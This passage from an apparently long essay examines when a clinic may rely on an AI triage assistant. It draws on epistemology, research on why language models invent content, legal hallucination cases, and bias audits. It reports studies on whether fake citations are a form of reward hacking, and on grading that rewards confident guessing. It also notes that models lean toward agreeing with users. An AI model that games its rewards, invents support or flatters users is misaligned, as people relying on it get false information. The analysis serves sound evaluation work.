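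The argument also counts some errors twice. If invented details sometimes lead the assistant to the wrong label, the clinic already counted those labels among the misses in its test, so discovering the cause doesn't raise the error rate. A known error rate defeats reliance on a label only if it exceeds the limit, or if the message belongs to a class with a higher rate, such as messages with photos. The test did not cover the one-line reasons, so if nurses copy "no fever" from a reason into a patient's record, the clinic needs a separate error rate and limit for that use.

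*From Hallucination to Reliability* also discusses an objection to judging a model by its track record alone, which Duede calls "brute inductivism". The objection is that this turns the study of scientific knowledge into an accounting exercise. A track record is most of what the clinic needs for sorting messages, but the objection has some force, because staff who know only the model's score cannot tell when it will stop applying.

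The sceptic can make a better argument using a lottery. The clinic knows that about 20 of the month's "routine" labels are wrong, but not which ones. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million knows that one ticket will win, but not which one. Pollock argues that she is not justified in believing that her ticket will lose, because she could reason in the same way about every ticket, and those beliefs together would contradict the fact that one will win. She is justified only in believing that hers will *very probably* lose. If she could be sure of losing, paying a dollar for a chance at a billion would be irrational, but at odds of one in a million she should buy the ticket.

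If Pollock is right, a nurse should believe that the risk for a particular message is 0.23%, rather than believe outright that the message is routine. This standard is stricter than the one people use in everyday talk about justified belief, but the clinic can accept it without changing its policy, because its error limit is also a probability.

The sceptic's best reply is that a machine's mistakes come without the signs that help people recognise an unreliable human source. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt. The problem may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), their answers are often better structured and more persuasive, which makes invented content harder for users to detect. A model's internal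 probabilities may match its accuracy, but *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that this does not by itself communicate anything to the user.

Signs of doubt, such as hesitation, can make a large difference to whether a source can be relied on. Suppose a colleague makes 1,000 statements and 10 are wrong. She hesitates over 8 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. A listener who checks every statement she hesitates over accepts the other 952 unchecked, and 2 of those, about 0.2%, are wrong. If a machine also makes 10 errors in 1,000 statements but sounds equally confident throughout, the listener accepts all 10, an error rate of 1%. If he can tolerate an error rate of at most 0.5%, he can rely on his colleague but not on the machine.

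The reply therefore shows that equal error rates do not justify equal reliance. The clinic could still rely on a machine that makes few enough errors, even if it gives no warning signs. The clinic's limit already accounts for the lack of warning signs, because it applies to labels that nobody checks. Some systems also now state how confident they are or decline to answer, and the clinic can test whether those signals help.

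### Flaws nobody knows about, and false reports of flaws

Suppose an overnight update makes the labels worthless and nobody at the clinic has heard. Philosophers disagree about whether a nurse who relies on them the next morning is still justified. Those who count unknown facts as defeaters usually hold that such facts prevent knowledge but not justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Alvin Goldman's case of Henry, who sees a real barn in a town full of papier-mâché imitations. He is justified in believing it is a barn, but he doesn't know it is, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

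Gilbert Harman took a similar view of evidence a person doesn't have. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, rejects this middle position, arguing that the missing evidence either makes no difference to knowledge or undermines it by defeating justification. Computational reliabilism, taken literally, is stricter, since the nurse becomes unjustified as soon as the process stops being reliable. She is blameless on all of these views. The clinic can't act on a fault it hasn't discovered, but it can catch most faults early by auditing the labels often enough.

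The case changes if the supplier sent a warning and the clinic's manager never opened it. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, holds that someone should have known a fact if she doesn't know it and other people legitimately expect something of her that requires knowing it. These expectations often come with a job. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* explains his view with a doctor who still believes stress causes stomach ulcers because he hasn't kept up with the evidence that bacteria cause them. Goldberg considers the doctor's belief unjustified. By the same reasoning, the manager could be unjustified in relying on the labels while a nurse, whose job doesn't include reading the supplier's notices, is still justified.

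Conee and Feldman reject this. They think such a person may have failed morally or professionally, but the evidence she has can still justify her belief. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* also defends the view that justification depends on a person's own evidence, and adds an account of "robust" justification to deal with Goldberg's cases. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* raises the separate problem that social expectations can be bad. A community might expect its members to disbelieve victims of sexual assault, but that expectation cannot make it reasonable to ignore what the victims say.

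Even if Goldberg is right, not every available warning counts as a reason not to rely on the system. *The No Defeater Clause* (Graf, 2025) gives the example of an unopened letter that would change someone's belief about where a friend is. If the letter is on her own desk, she may be required to read it. If it is on a colleague's desk, she could read it but need not, and if it is still at the post office, she cannot. The clinic can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance who receives the supplier's warnings.

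Jennifer Lackey also writes of "normative defeaters", but she means evidence that a person already has and ignores. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, discuss her example of Alice, whose normally reliable optometrist mistakenly tells her that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice dismisses the diagnosis for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. Lackey holds that Alice ought to believe the optometrist, and that this defeats her justification for believing there was an accident. Graham and Lyons agree that Alice has lost her justification, but they see no need to appeal to a duty to believe the diagnosis, because her evidence as a whole no longer supports her belief about the accident. At the clinic, the equivalent would be a manager who reads the warning and ignores it.

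The optometrist was wrong, so Alice's case also shows that misleading evidence of a flaw can defeat justification. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose view Baker-Hytch and Benton discuss, thinks that a person in Alice's position may still have knowledge, because her eyes are working, but that she is unreasonable to go on believing them, because people who habitually ignore such warnings will end up with less knowledge. Similarly, a nurse would be unreasonable to ignore a technician's mistaken report that the assistant was broken. Whether or not she still knew that the messages were routine, she ought to read them until someone had looked into the report.

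A mere feeling that the assistant is broken does not seem to defeat a user's justification for relying on it. Lackey thinks that even an unjustified belief can defeat a justified one, because holding both is incoherent. Graham and Lyons answer that the sensible way to resolve the incoherence is to give up the belief that has no evidence behind it. They seem right, because otherwise a nurse who had taken a dislike to the software could lose her justification for relying on it without learning anything about it.

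Someone can also hear about a real fault without realizing that it concerns her. According to *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the threatened belief is based on. If office staff see "routine" beside a message and assume that a nurse wrote it, news that the assistant has failed gives them no reason to doubt the label. The clinic's software should show where each label came from.

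### Whether the assistant's verdict replaces the nurse's judgment

Nurses will sometimes disagree with a label even when nobody has reported a fault. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed along with them, a view known as preemptionism. She argues from track records that if the authority is right more often than you are, letting your own opinion affect the result will tend to make it worse.

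Lange considers extending this view to AI but rejects the idea. An AI system may lack information that its user has, and its impressive record may lead her to assume it has already considered everything. It can also shape what she sees so thoroughly that she stops noticing its errors. And if it gives no reasons, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis gives up her own reasons without getting new ones.

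He proposes a "total evidence" view, on which an output counts as a strong reason but does not cancel the user's other reasons. She defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system. At the clinic, this would apply to a hospital letter pasted into the message box.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as repeated misses among patients writing in a second language.
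- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the receptionist's remark about breathlessness.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann, who defend a form of preemptionism, allow defeaters about the source's credibility. These could include bias and questions outside the area where the system was validated. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether the user's own knowledge of the case can also defeat reliance.

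Lange's argument is stronger here, at least for "routine" labels. The assistant's track record shows how well it judges what patients write, but the assistant had no access to the phone call. A mistaken override also adds only one unit of reading for the clinic, whereas a correct one can save 200 units. The preemptionist has a stronger case if a nurse wants to leave an "urgent" message unread because the patient worries a lot. Her evidence would have to be almost 80 times as common among routine messages as among urgent ones to lower the risk from 28% to 0.5%, and very few impressions of a patient are that informative.

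Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining and the other that it is sunny. He thinks the listener should believe neither, and should treat what to do as a separate question. It may be fine to choose at random between two equally good picnic spots, but a doctor who cannot decide between two diseases should not choose a treatment at random if the wrong one could do serious harm. Suppose the clinic ran a second assistant, just as accurate and with independent errors, and it marked as urgent a message that the first had marked routine. The risk would be 2.2%, more than four times the limit, so a nurse should read the message.

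Lange's view is demanding for users. A nurse who never opens messages labeled "routine" has no evidence of her own to weigh against the label. If the clinic wants her to notice Lange's four grounds, it has to bring them to her attention, for example with a filter that picks out messages with attachments and a button that lets receptionists flag a patient. Lange accepts that few current AI systems easily meet his conditions for deference, which include regular reliability checks and a way for users to detect defeaters. He thinks some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

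### How the clinic can restore its reliance

A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's theory, a conclusion becomes justified again if the reasons for it are sound and further reasons defeat all of its defeaters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways this can happen, using widgets that look blue under a blue light as an example. The observer may discover that there was no blue light. Or she may carry a widget into normal light and see that it is still blue, so the blue light, though real, no longer gives her a reason for doubt.

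Both can happen at the clinic. A technician who reported that the assistant was cutting off messages may find that he was looking at the wrong system. Or a nurse may open the photo that the assistant could not read and see that it shows an insurance card. The assistant still can't read photos, but its label on the text of that message is as reliable as its other labels.

Denying a reported fault may not be enough to justify relying on the labels. Suppose a technician reports that a fault has made the labels worthless, the supplier insists there is no fault, and the two are equally credible. Pollock calls the result provisional defeat. Each report undermines the other, but the technician's is still strong enough to keep the labels from being trustworthy evidence. The probabilities support the same conclusion, because a 50% chance of a fault is far above the 7% the clinic can tolerate.

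A small check would give better evidence than the supplier's denial. A clinician could read a random 100 of the messages that the assistant has marked routine since the reported fault began. If the labels are worthless, about 4% of those messages are urgent, and the chance of finding no urgent messages in the sample is 1.7%. If the assistant is working normally, that chance is 79%. Finding none is therefore 47 times as likely without the fault, so that result would lower the chance of a fault from 50% to about 2%. The nurses could then go back to skipping the messages marked routine.

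This check needs only 100 readings because the suspected fault is so drastic, whereas the clinic needed thousands to establish that the assistant was reliable in the first place. If the technician had reported a subtler fault that raised the error rate to 1%, finding no urgent messages among the 100 would still leave a nearly one-in-three chance that he was right.

If the fault is real and the supplier repairs it, the original reason for doubt is gone, but the repair may have changed how the assistant handles messages the fault never affected. So the clinic should rerun its test on old messages before the nurses once again stop reading.

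## Checking for invented content

The clinic's test did not cover the one-line reasons, so the temperature the patient never mentioned may have been a rare error or one of hundreds that month. To find out, the clinic has to decide what counts as an invention, then compare a sample of the reasons with the messages they describe.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Hallucination covers both false statements and unsupported ones. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the assistant writes "no fever" about a patient who did not mention her temperature, the note is unsupported even if she turns out to have no fever. If a patient misreads the box and writes that he takes 50 mg of a drug when he takes 5 mg, the note "takes 50 mg" is false, but his message supports it.

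Which fault matters more depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary, a translation or a list of a contract's deadlines wants to know what is in the document, so she should look for statements the document doesn't support. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the correct dose, and a source is useful to her mainly for checking it.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, so they compared the answers with the actual law. They suggest that faithfulness to the input would matter more for contract analysis or summaries. They also counted an answer as hallucinated if it falsely claimed that a source supported it, even if the legal point was correct. Lawyers need this stricter rule because a judge may look up the source.

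The clinic should check the one-line reason against the patient's message, because the reason is a very short summary of it. If nurses began asking the same assistant about doses, the clinic would have to check those answers against a drug reference.

### Why models invent

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. In post-training, they adjust the resulting "base model" to make it more useful and accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how invented content arises in pretraining and why it persists after post-training.

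Their argument about pretraining starts from the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability, and a tester can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. Suppose that the tester draws half of the statements from true text and half from random errors. A model that sorts these badly gives some errors as much probability as true statements, so it will also produce errors when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

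error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays this ratio is small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because whenever it is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

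A model seldom misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one at a time, and the training text may mention Einstein's birthday many times but someone else's only once, in an obituary, or never. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

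The result covers only base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything, so post-training could in principle teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues think grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". An answer that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns 0. Developers who choose the version of a model with the best score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

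They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and telling the model in the question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6,

while declining still earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A clinic that could accept one wrong answer in 200 would set *t* at 0.995, which makes the penalty 199.

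*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, a later version in *Nature*) shows how ordinary grading by accuracy can discourage a useful precaution. The researchers had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, compare the two answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. The precaution prevented almost two errors for every right answer it lost, yet it would have lowered the model in any ranking by accuracy. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the precaution raised the scores of all four models.

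### How well the explanation holds up

Models are notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the rarity of facts does not explain this. Web pages, CVs and other publications usually mention a published work many times, so few references should appear only once in the training text. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that counting rare facts cannot predict how often a model will invent a court case.

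The mathematics also depends on assumptions about what facts are like. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of the result, and *Innovation* (2026) examines its conditions. Roughly, the result assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no statement missing from the training text is much more likely to be true than another. Real facts sometimes violate the second assumption because one fact can imply another. Anyone who has read when a woman's twin was born can work out her birthday without having seen it. *Innovation* also notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative if the training text is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, and derives new bounds to complement the old ones.

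Researchers disagree about whether models will inevitably invent content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading makes it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

OpenAI is right in principle, but a model can decline to answer too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about many subjects, two small models each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30% and Gemma-2-9B on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. However, GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, which would make it tiresome to use.

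It is harder to show that training rewards cause models to invent content. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve downloadable models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

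Those results are expected if training rewards answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would make models invent more where invention would help them most, and it did not. The models may have supplied citations simply because someone asked for them. He concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments of roughly that kind, though not about citations. Giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) aims to get models to decline to answer without retraining them. Changing the reward can evidently reduce invention, whether or not the old reward caused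 it.

### How often current models invent

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer loses no points. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When the benchmark began a year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved by more than the difference in scores.

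The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user sees only the answers a model gives, and by this calculation about a quarter of Fable's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Someone who cannot check the answers would therefore do better with Carbon, even though Fable gets more questions right.

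A buyer therefore cannot infer a low rate of invention from a model's general ability. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found the same with earlier models in *AA-Omniscience*, where some models did well on tests of general ability but hallucinated a great deal. The buyer also cannot assume that these rates apply to her own task, because Artificial Analysis deliberately asks hard questions. The clinic's assistant works from the patient's message and doesn't need to recall an obscure fact, so its rate could be much lower, but the clinic has to measure it to find out.

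### Checking an output claim by claim

Suppose the assistant marks a mother's message about her son as "routine" and gives the reason "Small rash since Tuesday, no fever, eating normally." A clinician can check this reason in four steps.

1. Split the output into separate claims. This reason makes four: the rash is small, it began on Tuesday, the boy has no fever, and he is eating normally.
2. Look for the passage in the source that supports each claim. The mother wrote that a small rash appeared on Tuesday and that her son is eating as usual, but she did not mention his temperature. "No fever" is therefore unsupported.
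3. Count the unsupported claims, and also the outputs that contain at least one.
4. Compare the result with the error limit for the intended use.

Suppose the clinician checks 300 reasons, which contain 900 claims, and finds 14 unsupported claims in 12 of the reasons. The error rate is 1.6% per claim and 4% per reason. If office staff copy whole reasons into patients' records, the rate per reason matters more. At that rate, copying the reasons for all 8,660 "routine" messages would put invented details into about 346 records a month.

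Checking a reason means reading the message, which takes 1 unit of effort. If an invented detail in a patient's record does 50 units of harm on average, the error limit is 2%, and the reasons fail. If nurses use the reasons only to choose which "urgent" message to open first, they will soon read the message and can correct the mistake. An invented detail might then do only 5 units of harm, which puts the limit at 20%, and the reasons pass.

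Some inventions are also much worse than others. An invented "since Tuesday" may not matter, but an invented "no fever" could hide an infection, so the clinic should count the dangerous ones separately. It should also look for omissions, which this procedure does not find. If the mother's last line said that her son was struggling to breathe, a reason that left this out could still pass every step.

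Long outputs need a lower error rate per claim, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. If a legal brief has 20 citations, each 98% likely to be real, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. To bring that down to 5%, each citation would have to be 99.7% likely to be real. If errors cluster, for example in obscure areas of law, fewer briefs will contain a false citation, but those that do will tend to contain several.

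A lawyer should check a citation if the chance that it is invented exceeds the error limit. Kalai and Vempala mention the $5,000 fine that the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had to pay. If looking up a citation costs $10 of a lawyer's time and an invented one costs her $5,000, the limit is $10/$5,000, or 0.2%. A 2% chance of invention is ten times that, so she should look up every citation, even before counting the harm to her client.

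### What happened when lawyers relied on AI

Some companies told lawyers that they no longer had to worry about invented content. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its product used retrieval, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.

Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before testing. They put the questions to GPT-4 and three retrieval tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and reviewed the answers by hand. The retrieval tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, at 65%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two retrieval tools. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI,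 gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

These rates describe products from spring 2024, tested with questions designed to expose weaknesses, so they do not show how often today's tools fail in ordinary work. The causes of the failures are more lasting. A search can return a case with similar wording from the wrong jurisdiction or period, and a model can misread the right one. In one example, LexisNexis's tool applied the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

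Such errors sometimes go uncaught and end up in court filings. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In Britain, Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

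The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Lawyers do not seem to be using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases of invented content involve people representing themselves, whose habits may differ from lawyers'. The count also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and it can't be converted to an error rate without the total number of filings that used AI.

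Some of the remaining errors are harder to spot than an invented case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

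A lawyer has to check that each cited case exists, that it contains the quoted words, that it supports her point, and that no later decision has overruled it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a change to one US state's court rules that requires some of these checks. Filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

### What reduces invention and what makes it harmless

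Retrieval reduces invented content but cannot eliminate it, as the legal tools showed. Adding citations helps only if someone checks that each source supports its claim. Karnatak and colleagues include this check in the access they require. A citation that nobody checks may even do harm by making an invented claim look well supported.

Asking a model the same question several times exposes answers that vary, but not mistakes that it repeats. That is one reason why 9% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were still wrong after the agreement check. A second model may catch some of these mistakes, but it may also share others or add its own. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check whether citations were real, but the model began to label real works as invented when its search results got worse during the study. The clinic would have to test such a checker on cases with known answers before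 relying on it.

An independent check can go further and make the reliability of the source irrelevant. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. At 17 million lines, the proof was far too long for anyone to read through looking for an invented step.

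Mathematicians did not have to read the proof, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Claude had invented a step that did not follow, Lean would have rejected it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Even if Claude often invents references, that is no reason to doubt this proof, because nobody has to take Claude's word for any of it. People still have to trust the checking software and make sure that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the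 proof.

Few everyday tasks have a check this complete, although many have one for part of the work.

| Task | Independent check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Finding the factors of a large number | Multiplying them | Nothing, if any factors will do |
| Drawing up a staff rota | A program that tests it against the rules | Whether the rules are the right ones |
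| Quoting a document | A search for the exact words | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
| Citing a court case | A search of complete court records | Whether the case supports the point and is still good law |
| Writing software | Running tests | How it behaves on inputs that the tests leave out |
| Summarising a text or judging urgency | None that covers the whole task | Almost everything |

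The clinic could check quotations by requiring the assistant to support every claim in a reason with the patient's exact words. A simple program could then search the message for those words and reject every invented quotation, at almost no cost. If the patient had never mentioned her temperature, the assistant could support "no fever" only by quoting words about something else, and a person would still have to catch that. No such program can check the urgency label itself, because the correct label is not written in the message, so the clinic still depends on its test results for that.

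## Checking for errors that fall on one group or lean one way

The clinic's test results are averages over all its mail, and a good average can hide both forms of systematic bias. The system may make more errors for some groups than others, such as more misses among patients writing in a second language, or its errors may lean in one direction.

If the assistant rated every patient as slightly less urgent than they are, its errors would lean one way even though it treated all groups alike. A language model can also lean towards agreeing with its user, so a message that includes "I'm sure it's nothing" becomes more likely to be rated "routine". It can also favour whichever option the prompt lists first.

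Random errors matter less over many uses because they tend to cancel or spread out. Suppose the assistant also estimated how many hours each patient could safely wait, and its estimates were typically off by 2 hours in either direction. The average error over *n* patients would be about 2/√*n* hours, or 0.2 hours for 100 patients. If the estimates were also an hour too long on average, adding more patients would not reduce that hour.

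### A small group inside a good average

A higher error rate in one group is easy to overlook when that group is small. Suppose 5% of the assistant's "routine" verdicts concern people writing in a second language, a smaller group than in the earlier example.

| "Routine" verdicts on messages from | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing in a second language | 433 | 9 | 2.1% |
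| Everyone else | 8,227 | 11 | 0.13% |
| All patients | 8,660 | 20 | 0.23% |

The overall rate is within the 0.5% limit, but the rate for the small group is four times the limit. If 4% of this group's messages are urgent and the assistant correctly passes 90% of the routine ones, it misses nine of the group's 20 or so urgent messages each month, but only 11 of the 380 from everyone else. Someone in the group who sends one urgent message a year can expect the assistant to miss four or five in a decade.

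The clinic's ordinary test could easily fail to show this. A random sample of 600 "routine" verdicts contains about 30 from the group, and the chance that all 30 are correct is 53%. By the rule of three, 30 correct verdicts would show only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. The larger test of 3,500 verdicts would include about 175 from the group, of which three or four would be misses. But that test allows ten misses in total, so the assistant would probably pass unless someone sorted the misses by language.

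A separate sample of the group would reveal the problem. Reading all 433 of the group's "routine" messages from one month would take 433 units and turn up about nine misses, while an assistant exactly at the limit would make about two. Choosing the groups in advance matters here too, because if the clinic tested 20 groups that the assistant served equally well, one would probably look worse by chance.

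Even large studies can have too few cases in some groups. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians judged 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and found 165 hazards. The researchers treat any group with fewer than 30 hazards as too small for reliable conclusions. Only 62 of the 1,679 patients were Hispanic, so that group would contribute about six hazards at the overall rate. The clinic would need about a month and a half to receive 30 urgent messages from its second-language patients.

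### Where the bias comes from

Bias can enter when developers choose whose messages to train or test on. Basu and colleagues compared the Medicaid messages with 41 physician-written cases. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the Medicaid messages and 20% of the physician-written cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the hazards in the physician-written cases but 29.7% of those in the Medicaid messages. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the rates were 85.2% and 32.1%. The two sets also contained different kinds of hazard, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, a clinic that serves patients like these would learn little from the results on the physician-written cases.

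Developers can also introduce bias by measuring something convenient instead of what they care about. In the best-known case, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs and treated them as a measure of need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

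*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ordinary checks could have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

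*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health. Government Technology quotes the researchers as saying a change of this kind reduced bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth gives 86%. The day after the study appeared, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group asking it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

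The clinic's assistant would have a similar fault if its developers had used quick replies to past messages as a sign that those messages were urgent. In *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, 68.4% of message threads from patients who preferred English got a reply within one business day, compared with 58.0% for patients who preferred Spanish. After adjusting for time, postal area and clinic, the gap was 4.1 percentage points. An assistant trained on those reply times could learn to treat messages from patients who prefer Spanish as less urgent.

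The people who label the cases can pass on their own bias. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, cite studies in which the urgency that emergency departments assigned varied with patients' sex, race, language and insurance. If the clinic's own clinicians underestimate the urgency of messages in imperfect English, an assistant that does the same will look accurate. The clinic can partly check for this by finding out what later happened to the patients, but a patient whom nobody referred to hospital will not appear in the admission records.

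Finally, the way staff use the labels can create a gap between groups. Suppose patients who get no answer usually phone, so the receptionist catches some of the assistant's misses. Patients who find it hard to speak the language may not phone, and then the receptionist won't catch the misses that affect them. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, a person and an AI system can do better together overall while failing a particular group. The clinic should therefore compare how long urgent patients in each group wait, as well as how the assistant labels their messages.

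### Experiments that change only the stated identity

Researchers test whether a model responds to a person's identity by giving it two versions of a case that differ only in the identity stated. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if the answers differ, the change in identity is the cause, although the experiment can't show why the model responded to it. This inference also requires that the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same case.

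Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models on 9,346 emergency cases by swapping each patient's gender and first name. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The swap changed the rating in 9.9% of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano, the least affected model, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the most affected.

A rating can change in either direction, so those figures do not measure bias against women. Nemotron's changes were split almost evenly, with slightly more going against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12% of cases, but it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 cases and the man as less urgent in 10.

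Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of each case practically identical. Gemini-3-Flash then gave different ratings in only 0.5% of cases, down from 11.7%. DeepSeek still gave different ratings in 11.9% of cases, but no longer favoured either sex. Nemotron's rate rose to 63.5%, so most of its rating changes were probably inconsistency rather than a response to gender.

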